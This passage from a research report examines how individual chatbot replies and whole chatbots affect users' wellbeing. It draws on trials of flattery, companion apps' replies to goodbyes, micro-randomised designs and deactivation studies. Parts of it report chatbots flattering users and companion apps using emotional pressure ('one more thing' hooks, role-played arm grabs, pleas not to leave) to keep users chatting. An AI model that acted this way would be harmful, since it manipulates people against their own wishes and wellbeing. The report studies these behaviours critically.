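| Imagined | 804 | One reply, in a warm or a neutral style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
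| Imagined | 801 | One reply, supposedly from an AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real | 800 | The chatbot's behaviour over eight turns | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for so little text. They were smaller in the third experiment, where people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because people already have firm views about a real quarrel. But that experiment also compared two policies instead of two replies, which could also explain the smaller effects.

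The first two experiments partly solve the problem of bundled features because they varied style and supposed source separately from content. Neither style nor supposed source had a detectable effect on the two ratings, so warmth of tone doesn't explain the result. However, the flattering replies also included less about the other person's point of view, which may have reduced people's willingness to apologise as much as the praise did.

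None of the experiments had a neutral reply for comparison, so the results can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or disapproval made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

The willingness ratings measure intentions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after flattery. These messages are closer to behaviour than the ratings, although writing an apology for a study is much easier than apologising in real life.

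Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. Training on approval would therefore favour these replies. But the experiments did not measure wellbeing, and flattery could improve or harm it. For example, someone told they were right may feel better that evening but lose a friend over the following month.

### Replies to a goodbye

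In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They first sent 1,200 goodbyes to six apps. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The sixth, designed for wellbeing, sent no such replies.

The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 adults, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. At the end, each participant sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

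| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for a calm and peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| A remark that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea not to leave, because the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

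This is probably the cleanest published test of a single chatbot reply. Each person had a real conversation and then received a randomly assigned reply, and software recorded what they did next. The "one more thing" reply kept people in the conversation about 1 SD longer, an effect large enough to detect in a trial with a few dozen participants. Some of the effect arises because people naturally respond to that reply by asking what the thing is.

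Staying longer did not mean people were enjoying themselves. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the same reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but how pleasant participants expected it to be to continue was between 56 and 58 in every group. The researchers also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which the person had written back. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. A developer who used session length as an outcome label would reward replies that keep people from leaving when they want to.

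The second experiment also varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye, but whether it lasted 5 or 15 minutes made no detectable difference. The effects of some replies may therefore depend little on the earlier conversation. However, a hook that works by arousing curiosity is a special case, and the effect of a sympathetic remark probably depends much more on what the user has just said.

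Asking people what they think of a reply does not reliably detect the problem either. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 74 out of 100 for the arm-grabbing reply, 46 for a neutral goodbye, and 43 for the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest.

In these experiments, researchers directly observed behaviour only in the Dutch button experiment and when measuring how long users stayed and how many messages they sent after saying goodbye. Koko's users reported their own behaviour. Ratings of willingness to apologise, call a helpline or leave an app measure intentions. The measures closest to wellbeing are De Freitas and colleagues' questions about the anger, guilt and enjoyment participants felt just after the chatbot's reply. None of the experiments tracked participants'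 mood even into the next day.

### Randomising the same person many times

A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each participant again and again, often hundreds of times. Researchers use it mostly for phone apps that send prompts. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, describe its parts, which work in this order:

1. The researchers choose the *decision points*, the moments when the app could send something, such as four times a day.
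2. At each decision point the app checks *availability*. Someone who is driving, for example, is unavailable and gets no message.
3. If the person is available, the app decides at random whether to send a message. The researchers set the *randomisation probability*, which can depend on what has happened so far.
4. The app records the *proximal outcome* soon afterwards, such as the person's mood half an hour later.

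An experiment can randomise between several types of message as well as no message. One trial of an app for reducing cannabis use had six types of message and a no-message option.

This design cancels out lasting differences between people, as comparing one therapy client's sessions does. Unlike those comparisons, it also accounts for changes from one moment to the next, because the app takes the person's state into account and then decides at random who gets the message.

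The usual result is the *causal excursion effect*, the average effect of sending a message now, given how the app otherwise sends messages. For an outcome such as mood, it is

E[Y(Ā, 1) − Y(Ā, 0) | I = 1]

Here Ā is the series of messages the person has already received under the trial's rule, 1 means sending a message now, and 0 means not sending one. I = 1 restricts the average to moments when the person is available. Lin and Qian study yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone opens the app, so they use the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages instead of their difference.

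A hypothetical app sends a supportive message more often when the user's last mood rating was low. The table covers 1,000 available moments, with mood rated from 0 to 10.

| Last mood rating | Moments | Chance of a message | Later mood with message | Later mood without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 75% | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
| Higher | 600 | 25% | 7.1 | 7.0 | +0.1 |

The excursion effect is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.22 points. A simple comparison would suggest that messages lower mood, since it averages 5.3 after a message and about 6.5 without one. The average is lower after a message because the app sends most of its messages to people who already feel low.

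Researchers correct this by weighting each moment by one divided by the probability of what happened. The 300 low moments with a message then count as 400, and the 150 higher moments with a message count as 600. The moments without a message are weighted the same way, and the difference between the weighted averages is the correct 0.22. Nobody can do this reliably with therapy records, because nobody knows how likely the therapist was to say something else.

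The excursion effect, like the effect of a reply, depends on how the app behaves the rest of the time. It therefore shows whether the app should send messages a little more or less often than it did in the trial, not how always sending them compares with never sending them.

### A trial that measured mood

*Addressing mental health with daily-life ecological momentary interventions (ALERT)* (University of Twente, 2026) reports a micro-randomised trial that measured wellbeing. For 16 days, 72 mostly young people at risk of mental disorders rated their mood four times a day. They received a short exercise after two of each day's four ratings, chosen at random, and rated their mood again half an hour after all four. If nobody had missed a rating, the trial would have produced 4,608 pairs of mood ratings, half of them with an exercise in between.

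The four kinds of exercise had different effects:

- Gratitude and savouring, which means dwelling on something pleasant, increased positive feelings and reduced negative ones.
- Acceptance of unpleasant feelings also increased positive feelings, but it reduced negative ones only when people were feeling worse.
- Cognitive restructuring, in which people question a harsh thought, improved neither.

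The results suggest that a short text can change people's mood for at least half an hour, and that which text works best depends on how they feel at the time. However, the texts were exercises that people had to carry out, and they were compared only with sending nothing. Participants also knew whether they had just done an exercise, so some may have reported feeling better because they thought they should.

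Depression, anxiety and wellbeing also improved over the trial. Every participant received all four exercises, so the random assignment can't establish whether the exercises caused these improvements.

The result for cognitive restructuring shows the risk of relying on short-term outcomes. The technique is central to cognitive behavioural therapy. It may need practice or more than half an hour to work, or it may not help in this form. A developer who selected exercises by their effect on mood half an hour later would drop it in either case.

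### From the next half hour to the end of the study

The standard analysis of micro-randomised trials had covered only proximal outcomes, so researchers had to assume that short-term benefits lasted. Qian developed the distal excursion effect to address this problem. An earlier section of this report used it to define the effect of a reply on a later outcome.

If an app decides at ten moments whether to send a message, there are 1,024 possible sequences of decisions, and with 200 moments there are more than 10⁶⁰. Older methods that try to model the outcome of every sequence need strong assumptions to cope with so many. Qian's definition avoids modelling every sequence by varying only one decision at a time. Researchers can then compare the final scores of people who did and didn't receive a message at that moment, using the same weights as in the mood example.

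Randomisation guarantees positivity and ignorability, two of the conditions that are doubtful in ordinary chat logs. The experiment still requires that one participant's messages do not affect another participant.

The distal effect includes moments when people are unavailable and counts the difference at those moments as zero, whereas the ordinary excursion effect leaves those moments out. If a message raises final wellbeing by 0.05 SD for people who are available, and 40% are available at that moment, the distal effect is 0.02 SD. Two trials of the same message could therefore produce different distal effects just because participants in one were available less often.

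Repeated randomisation also reduces the number of people needed to measure tiny effects. If two kinds of reply differ by 0.001 SD and their effects add up, an experiment that randomises each of the 280 replies a user receives in a month would need about 110,000 people, compared with 32 million if it randomised only one reply per person. However, the result would be an average over all 280 replies, so it would not show which of them mattered.

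This method fits the question of the woman and her two replies most closely, because it links one message to an outcome people care about. But it was designed for prompts, and a conversation differs from a series of prompts in several ways.

### When the message is a reply

In a conversation the user chooses the decision points, whereas in a trial of prompts the researchers do. Someone who writes 40 messages provides ten times as many decision points as someone who writes four, so an average over turns mostly describes talkative users. A reply can also change how many decision points follow. In the goodbye experiment, people sent an average of 3.6 further messages after one reply and 0.2 after another. An analysis of turns would compare many later messages with very few, and the people in the two groups would no longer be comparable. Measuring everyone's mood at a fixed time, such as the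 following evening, avoids this problem, provided that people answer whether or not they have used the chatbot again.

The half-hour measure from the Twente trial would not be easy to use with AI replies either. Half an hour after one reply, the user may have received ten more, and a mood question after each one would tire people.

In a trial of prompts, sending nothing is a natural comparison because people don't know that a message might have come. In a conversation, people notice when no reply comes, and even a delay could affect them. A reply therefore has to be compared with another reply, but Cheng and colleagues had trouble finding a neutral one, which suggests that a truly neutral reply doesn't exist. The effects of two sensible replies will also usually differ less than those of a message and no message, so the difference is harder to detect.

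### Which replies researchers may randomise

Both replies have to be acceptable for the person who might receive them. The system can ensure this by writing two candidates and checking both before choosing one at random. If only one passes, the user gets that one, and the turn counts as unavailable for randomisation.

The Koko trial shows how such a rule can limit what researchers learn. Everyone saw the crisis services before the two groups' experiences diverged. The bot then asked people in the treatment group how likely they were to use the services. Those who said they were very likely to do so skipped the rest of the exchange, because Jaroszewski and colleagues considered it unethical to delay them. The researchers had written the remaining information for reluctant people, but they could not compare those people across the two groups because the bot had not asked the control group the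 question. They recommend asking everyone in future trials, which would make the comparison possible without delaying anybody's access.

Consent is a harder problem. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed the company to share their posts for research, and Koko routinely assigned people to different versions of its app. Harvard's review board approved analysis of the existing anonymous data. In a separate survey, Koko's users were 18 on average, so many were probably minors. Jaroszewski and colleagues leave open how much users should know about such experiments, and whether health apps should have to offer more benefit for the same risk because their users are more vulnerable.

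The Dutch trial shows that researchers can ask people with suicidal thoughts for consent. Visitors to the helpline's website chose whether to join, had to be at least 16, and could take the self-test for suicidal thoughts without taking part. More than a thousand people with severe suicidal thoughts agreed. A chatbot developer could ask for consent when someone sets up an account or on a day when they are not in distress. It could also let people withdraw at any time without losing access to the chatbot.

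Such experiments are arguably less objectionable than they sound, because developers already change their chatbots' replies for all users at once, often without knowing whether the change helps. Testing a change on half of the volunteers first exposes fewer people to a mistake and makes the mistake easier to notice. This argument holds only if the developer does not already know which reply is better and stops the test once the answer is clear. It does not justify sending someone in distress a reply that the developer expects to be worse.

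Even replies that seem mild can hurt some people. De Freitas and colleagues had ethical approval and tested their manipulative goodbyes on paid adults after a short chat, but one participant later wrote on Reddit that the chatbot had reminded them of a former partner who threatened suicide if they left. A trial with distressed users would need someone to watch for such reactions as it ran, because an average effect on mood would not reveal them.

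### How close published trials have come

Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomises a chatbot's replies turn by turn and then measures users' wellbeing. Several studies have done part of this. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study that randomly chose each day which of five systems would produce a participant's motivational message. Participants rated their mood each day before that choice, so the next day's rating could serve as an outcome. But each person got only one message a day, and the messages weren't replies in a conversation.

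*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) measured momentary happiness around brief chats about emotional topics. It compared chatting with journaling, so it can show whether the conversations helped but not which replies did. The chatbot in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of a single message. It offers stressed users a short exercise, asks them to rate how well it worked, and uses the ratings to choose later exercises. But the pilot study, with 21 people, compared whole versions of the chatbot.

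A first trial could combine these parts without new technology. Adult volunteers would use a chatbot for a few weeks and rate their mood every evening, including on days when they had not used it. Each time a user seemed moderately upset but not in danger, the system would choose at random between two replies that clinicians had approved, such as a question about the problem and a suggestion for a small practical step. The trial could estimate the average effect of that choice on the evening's mood, but not the effect on any one volunteer.

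## Trials of whole chatbots

Most chatbot trials randomise who gets access to a chatbot, which version people use or what they talk to it about, rather than individual replies. Researchers then compare the groups, sometimes months later. This measures the effect of the assigned access, version or topic, averaged over all the conversations people had.

### Access for six months and for a year

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial that randomised access to an AI-powered mental health app among 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations. Women given access also slept better and missed less work, and the researchers found no evidence of harm.

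In this trial, women with access to the app were more likely to seek traditional psychotherapy, contrary to the worry that such apps keep people away from therapists. This does not explain most of their improvement, however. Use of the app was high in the first month and then declined, but the benefit lasted. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that short use was enough because women kept up the practices the app had promoted.

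That makes the benefit hard to trace to particular replies. If a woman felt better in the sixth month, the causes could include a suggestion from the second week, five months of acting on it, and a therapist she found in the meantime. There might be no sign of these causes in her recent chats.

A year-long trial of Rosie, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers, found no mental health benefit. Norell and colleagues published the trial in JAMA Network Open, and Gallagher (2026) reports the results in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*. The researchers randomly assigned 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups to either Rosie or a monthly children's book club. Rosie's users earned 50 cents per question, up to $45, and nearly all asked at least one. After 12 months, the groups differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point anxiety questionnaire and by 0.23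 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, both well within what chance could produce.

The 95% confidence intervals rule out average differences of much more than 1 point in either direction. But the participants had little room to improve, because their median PHQ-9 score at the start was only 3 out of 27. The trial is good evidence that Rosie does little for the average new mother's mood, but it is weak evidence about mothers who are depressed.

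Two other results are easy to misinterpret. Participants who used Rosie more had anxiety scores 1.6 points higher, but nobody randomised how much they used it, and anxious mothers may ask more questions. Among those who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group reported 40% more pregnancy complications. That could be due to chance. But all the outcomes were self-reported, so Rosie may also have taught women to recognise symptoms that others overlooked, which would make a useful chatbot look harmful.

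### Voice, topic and empathy

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that supplied the loneliness scores discussed earlier. The trial compared versions of ChatGPT with each other. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages.

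With time spent chatting held constant, people who used either voice ended less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Those given personal topics ended lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own. These differences were all small, and they are less reliable than they look because the voices led people to chat for longer. Users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and text users 4.4. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen text users, which undoes part of the randomisation.

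The trial's best-known finding is that people who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. Because participants chose how long to chat, the chatting may not have caused this. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that does not account for someone who had a bad month and therefore became lonelier and chatted more.

The versions also differed in many ways at once. Software classed an average of 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathic, compared with 29% for the neutral voice, yet the text users ended slightly lonelier. Empathy may not explain the difference in loneliness, because the neutral voice also had different instructions and people typing disclosed more about themselves.

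*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* comes closer to isolating one feature of the replies, empathy. Its coaching chatbot encourages people to exercise and has three versions that follow the same plan. One has instructions to avoid empathy. Another shows whatever empathy its language model produces unaided. The third checks for remarks that invite empathy, such as "I could have done better", and responds to them much as a health professional would.

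Participants used each version in turn over six weeks. They had trouble telling the versions apart, and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. But their step counts rose more on average with the more empathic versions, and their intention to follow the chatbot's advice rose faster with the third version than with the first.

If that pattern is real, a developer who relied on users' ratings would choose the wrong version. However, the six-week study has results for only 13 people. Comparing each person with themselves makes a small sample more informative, but 13 people are only enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations (SD) of the within-person differences. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take about 3,100 people. What people learned from one version could also affect how much they walked while using the next.

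### Advice in a single conversation

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested a much shorter exposure in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, led the trial, which included a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. A control group chatted with it about hobbies.

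Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 60% of the control group, whose advice was mostly about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score, on which one point is roughly one standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, the personal-issue group scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, it scored 0.02 points lower (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). A lasting benefit of more than about 0.04 points over the hobby chat is therefore unlikely.

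People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but this link was at least as strong for advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. A developer who used "followed the advice" as an outcome label could therefore mistake this readiness for an effect of the advice.

The researchers also randomised how the chatbot gave personal advice. Giving it people's background details and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05. Instructions to give safer or more practical advice made no detectable difference to wellbeing. The 0.05 increase is one of the few published estimates of how a change in a chatbot's replies affects wellbeing weeks later, but it should probably be replicated before anyone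 relies on it, since the researchers tested three changes. Even with the personal details, advice did no better than the hobby chat.

Luettgau and colleagues counted the people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened by the follow-up, since an average might hide such harm. About 6 to 8% had worsened. The share was similar in every group, including the one that had talked about hobbies, so these figures are not evidence that the chatbot's advice caused the worsening.

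The trial could not measure the effects of the worst replies, because a filter caught potentially harmful replies and had the chatbot write new ones before participants saw them. A later manual review judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful, enough to have reached 22 people.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment, taking chatbots away, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked the sites of common assistants, and the researchers checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

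Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for longer. That group also met more people face to face (0.18 SD) and felt more supported (0.10 SD). Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered again. Mood and general wellbeing did not differ detectably between the groups at either point, so a developer who tracked only mood would have missed the effect.

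The evidence is decent but not conclusive. If giving up AI had no effect, chance would still produce a difference in loneliness this large about 3 times in 100. The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.3 SD, three times as large as the one they found. In the control group, 26% of people dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the others, although correcting for this gave similar results. Participants knew what the researchers had asked of them, and those who complied for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while those who complied for one day earned about $6. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join, so those who depend on it most are probably missing.

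Participants had mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, which was the main use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small occasions for contact with other people. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

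If this is right, a good reply about a recipe can make someone a little lonelier. Nobody reading the transcript would identify the reply as a cause, and giving a better recipe would not have prevented the effect.

### Compared with what?

Like a single reply, a whole chatbot helps or harms only relative to an alternative. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that choosing a different alternative can change both the size of the chatbot's effect and whether it is positive or negative. The same happens in medicine, where a drug can look effective against a placebo but useless, or even harmful, against the existing treatment.

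In an experiment Tappin gives as an example, people spent 15 minutes chatting with GPT-3, chatting with a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the chatbot and stranger groups and did not fall in the other two. The chatbot therefore helped compared with YouTube but made no difference compared with a stranger. It might well have looked harmful compared with an evening with a friend, which the experiment did not include.

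The trials in this section also used very different comparisons. The table adds the trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers built to treat mental disorders.

| What people used | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | A waiting list | Depression scores fell by 3.5 points more in four weeks |
| Mental health app in Mexico | No access to the app | Mental health 0.3 SD better |
| Rosie | A children's book club | No detectable difference |
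| Personal advice from GPT-4o | A chat with GPT-4o about hobbies | 0.09 worse at first, no detectable difference later |
| Everyday AI assistants | Two weeks without them | About 0.10 SD lonelier, no detectable difference in mood |

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to Therabot or a waiting list. According to Gallagher, depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Tappin cites research suggesting that waiting lists can make people worse, perhaps because knowing about a treatment but not getting it is stressful. If that happened here, the harm of waiting accounts for part of the 3.5-point difference. But a waiting list is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise wait months for a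 therapist.

Rosie was tested against a more demanding comparison, a book club with monthly books and optional contact with staff, which Norell and colleagues note may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The same may have happened in a three-month pilot of the chatbot's Spanish version, reported in *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*. Anxiety and stress fell significantly among the chatbot's users, but not by significantly more than in the book club, so the pilot would have looked like a success without that comparison.

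In the advice trial, the choice of control group may even have determined whether advice appeared to raise or lower wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues write that advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, but also that conversations temporarily boosted it. Both can be true because the first is relative to the hobby chat and the second to how people felt beforehand. If the control group had spent 20 minutes alone with their problems instead, the advice group might have had higher wellbeing than the control group.

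Tappin makes a similar objection to the experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues. One of them compared a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to regard the user's actions as morally unacceptable. A loyal friend might flatter the user at least as much as the sycophantic chatbot did.

Combining trials does not remove the difficulty. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, found an average benefit of 0.40 SD for depression in ten studies but almost none for anxiety (0.03 SD) in eight. The depression results varied far more than chance would explain, possibly in part because the studies used different comparison groups. A single trial with two comparison groups is more informative, such as the trial of Kai, which used group therapy and a waiting list.

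Tappin thinks a chatbot's effect on society should be judged against what people would have done without it, and that researchers need better evidence of what that is. This alternative will differ between users. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a person's only if they had said they wanted the AI. A trial that assigns everyone to a chatbot averages its effects on people who want one and people who would much rather talk to a human.

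Using a chatbot can also change the alternatives to it. After talking to the AI, people were more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally wanted a person. Shi and colleagues also analysed the 981-person trial and found that a month of personal conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from people. Tappin points out that once everyone has a chatbot, the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to one.

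The comparison between replies A and B to the woman who wrote at two in the morning is clear but narrow. Reply B could be better than A even if both leave her worse off than calling her sister would have.

### Dividing an effect among replies

Dividing a trial's total effect by the average number of replies per person, as with Kai earlier, gives a rough estimate of a typical reply's effect. The average has to include everyone with access to the chatbot, even people who never used it.

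In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 300,000 messages among 981 people is about 306 each, or 153 replies if the chatbot wrote half of them. That trial had no group without a chatbot, so it provides no total effect to divide. Three other results do, with assumed but plausible numbers of replies:

| Result | Total effect | Replies per person (assumed) | Average per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health app in Mexico | 0.3 SD | 300 over six months | 0.001 SD |
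| Personal details in the advice trial | 0.05 SD | 10 in 20 minutes | 0.005 SD |
| Loneliness and everyday AI use | 0.10 SD | 280 over two weeks | 0.0004 SD |

An experiment on one reply would need 640,000 people per group to detect even the largest of these averages, according to Lehr's formula. The averages could be several times too high or too low, depending on the true number of replies. There are also more fundamental reasons not to treat them as the effects of actual replies.

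The effects of individual replies need not add up to the effect of the whole chatbot. Suppose an app explains a breathing exercise ten times, any one explanation is enough to learn it, and the exercise raises a woman's wellbeing by 0.3 SD. Dividing that effect equally gives 0.03 SD per explanation, but removing any one explanation would have zero effect, because she would still learn the exercise from the other nine.

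The effects of individual replies can also cancel out. A chatbot like Rosie, which appeared to have no overall effect, might send 50 replies that each raise a user's wellbeing by 0.002 SD and 50 that each lower it by the same amount. The total effect would be zero, but a developer who could find the harmful replies and replace them with neutral ones would improve users' wellbeing by 0.1 SD.

Alternatively, a few replies may produce most of a chatbot's effect. If one message in the Mexican app persuaded a tenth of the women to see a therapist, and therapy improved their mental health by 0.5 SD, that message would have raised the average by 0.05 SD, fifty times the typical share in the table.

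Part of a chatbot's total effect may not depend on what its replies contain. People may feel better because they have something to turn to at night, or lonelier because they stopped asking colleagues for help. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the effect on loneliness was no larger among people who had spent more time per day with AI, although it was larger among those who had used ChatGPT for longer overall. If every reply contributed equally, one would expect a larger effect among people who had spent more time per day.

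In a trial that gives some people a chatbot and others none, each reply's average share of the effect also reflects a comparison with having no chatbot. The difference in effect between two sensible replies will usually be much smaller.

A developer can test whether a new model is better for people by running a trial of the whole chatbot. Suppose a user gets 200 replies in a month, and each raises wellbeing by 0.0005 SD more than the old model's reply would. If these effects add up, users of the new model end the month 0.1 SD better off. A trial of the whole chatbot could detect that difference with about 1,600 people per group, whereas detecting the improvement from one reply would take about 64 million per group.

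## Records of real conversations

Developers already store far more conversations than any trial will produce, including some with people who would never join one. Studying these records is cheap and doesn't change what the chatbot tells anyone. But because nobody ran an experiment, researchers need another way to separate the effect of a reply from the effect of the circumstances in which the chatbot sent it.

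### What simple correlations show

The simplest approach is to compare people who use chatbots with people who don't. *Generative AI chatbot use for mental health support* (Russell and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, late 2026) surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. A Russian summary by Khusainov (2026), *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой*, reports that 34% had ever turned to a chatbot for mental health support, and 27% had done so in the past month. These recent users were more likely to have marked symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also talked to friends and relatives about their problems more often, but were no more likely to see a psychologist, psychotherapist or psychiatrist.

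In many cases the symptoms probably came first, and people who are struggling seem to look for help in several places at once. In another survey of young Americans, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), those who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of using chatbots for advice about it.

The result for professional help is harder to interpret. People with more symptoms would normally see professionals more often, so equal rates could mean that chatbots had replaced therapy for some of them. But John-Patrick Allem, who led the survey of 1,500, thinks embarrassment, cost and the difficulty of getting an appointment lead young people to chatbots. These obstacles also keep people away from therapists, so the same pattern would appear even if chatbots didn't influence anyone's decision to seek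 help.

A larger survey of American adults, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. Harvard Kennedy School describes the study, and HMP Global Learning Network gives the figures. Compared with people who did not use AI, daily users scored 1.08 points higher for depressive symptoms, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI caused the symptoms, one might expect the heaviest users to have the most, and the two estimates are too imprecise to rule out that they do.

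*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,451 Reddit users who had written about the companion chatbot Replika as "my Replika" or "my Rep". It compared each person's posts from the year before their first post or comment in a Replika forum with those from the year after. It also matched these people with comparison groups of similar Reddit users who discussed general chatbots, discussed voice assistants or did not post about AI assistants.

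The study's method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, suppose posts expressing loneliness rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among similar people. The estimated effect of Replika would be the difference between the two increases, 0.6 percentage points. In the actual data, Replika users came to write more about grief and other people, and also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

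This is better evidence than a survey, because the method removes lasting differences between people as well as trends that affect everyone. But it can't remove the effect of something that happened to a user around the time they started using Replika. A widow might download it because her husband has died, and then write about grief for a year. The start dates are also uncertain, since some people may have used Replika for months before they first posted about it. Joining a forum where people discuss their feelings could also change what someone writes about without changing how they feel.

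The surveys and the Reddit study concern the use of a chatbot as a whole. Suh and colleagues' SENSE-7 data come closer to measuring the effect of a single reply, because participants rated each reply as well as each of the 695 conversations. Conversations with even one poorly rated reply had substantially lower overall empathy ratings and lower engagement.

A bad reply may well spoil a conversation, but part of this link is arithmetic. If a user gives four replies a 5 and one reply a 1, the average is 4.2, even if the bad reply didn't affect how the user saw the others. An irritable user may also rate everything low, and a chatbot that misunderstands a problem in one turn has probably misunderstood it in others. The ratings also measure perceived empathy, not whether the bad reply left anyone feeling worse the next day.

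### The habits of crisis counsellors

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) is a more careful attempt to get causal answers from records. It uses data from Crisis Text Line, where trained volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. The paper examines whether the service could get better results by giving more conversations to counsellors with certain habits, such as writing long messages or using positive language.

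The study covered 4,861 counsellors who had each taken at least 80 conversations. Together they had taken 1,180,473 conversations, or 83% of the service's total. The researchers calculated their statistics from each counsellor's first 80 conversations, about 389,000 in all.

The study had two measures of success. The first was whether the texter rated the conversation as helpful. Texters rated only 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. The second was whether the conversation came to a proper close, as 72% did, or ended because the texter stopped answering. This measure exists for every conversation but is crude, since a texter may stop answering because their phone battery has died.

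Zhang and colleagues define the effect they want as

E[Y | T = τJ] − E[Y | T = τK]

Here Y is the outcome of a conversation, and τJ and τK are the tendencies of two counsellors, J and K. The formula gives the expected difference in outcome if the service assigned a conversation to J instead of K. Two biases make this difference hard to estimate from the records.

The first bias arises because counsellors get different clients. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations in the morning and 22% in the afternoon. Between midnight and six in the morning, 75% of conversations closed properly, compared with 68% between noon and six in the evening. A counsellor who works nights may look better at closing conversations than a colleague who works afternoons, even if they write the same things.

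The second bias arises because counsellors react to texters, which is the responsiveness problem from psychotherapy research. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "you're welcome". Counsellors write this after a texter thanks them, and texters who say thank you are probably satisfied already. The phrase would therefore correlate with good outcomes, but telling counsellors to use it more often would be pointless.

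Counsellors choose their shifts, but within a shift the service assigns texters to them at random. To correct for the first bias, the researchers therefore compared counsellors only within the same three-month period, day of the week and six-hour block, such as Wednesdays from midnight to six in early 2017.

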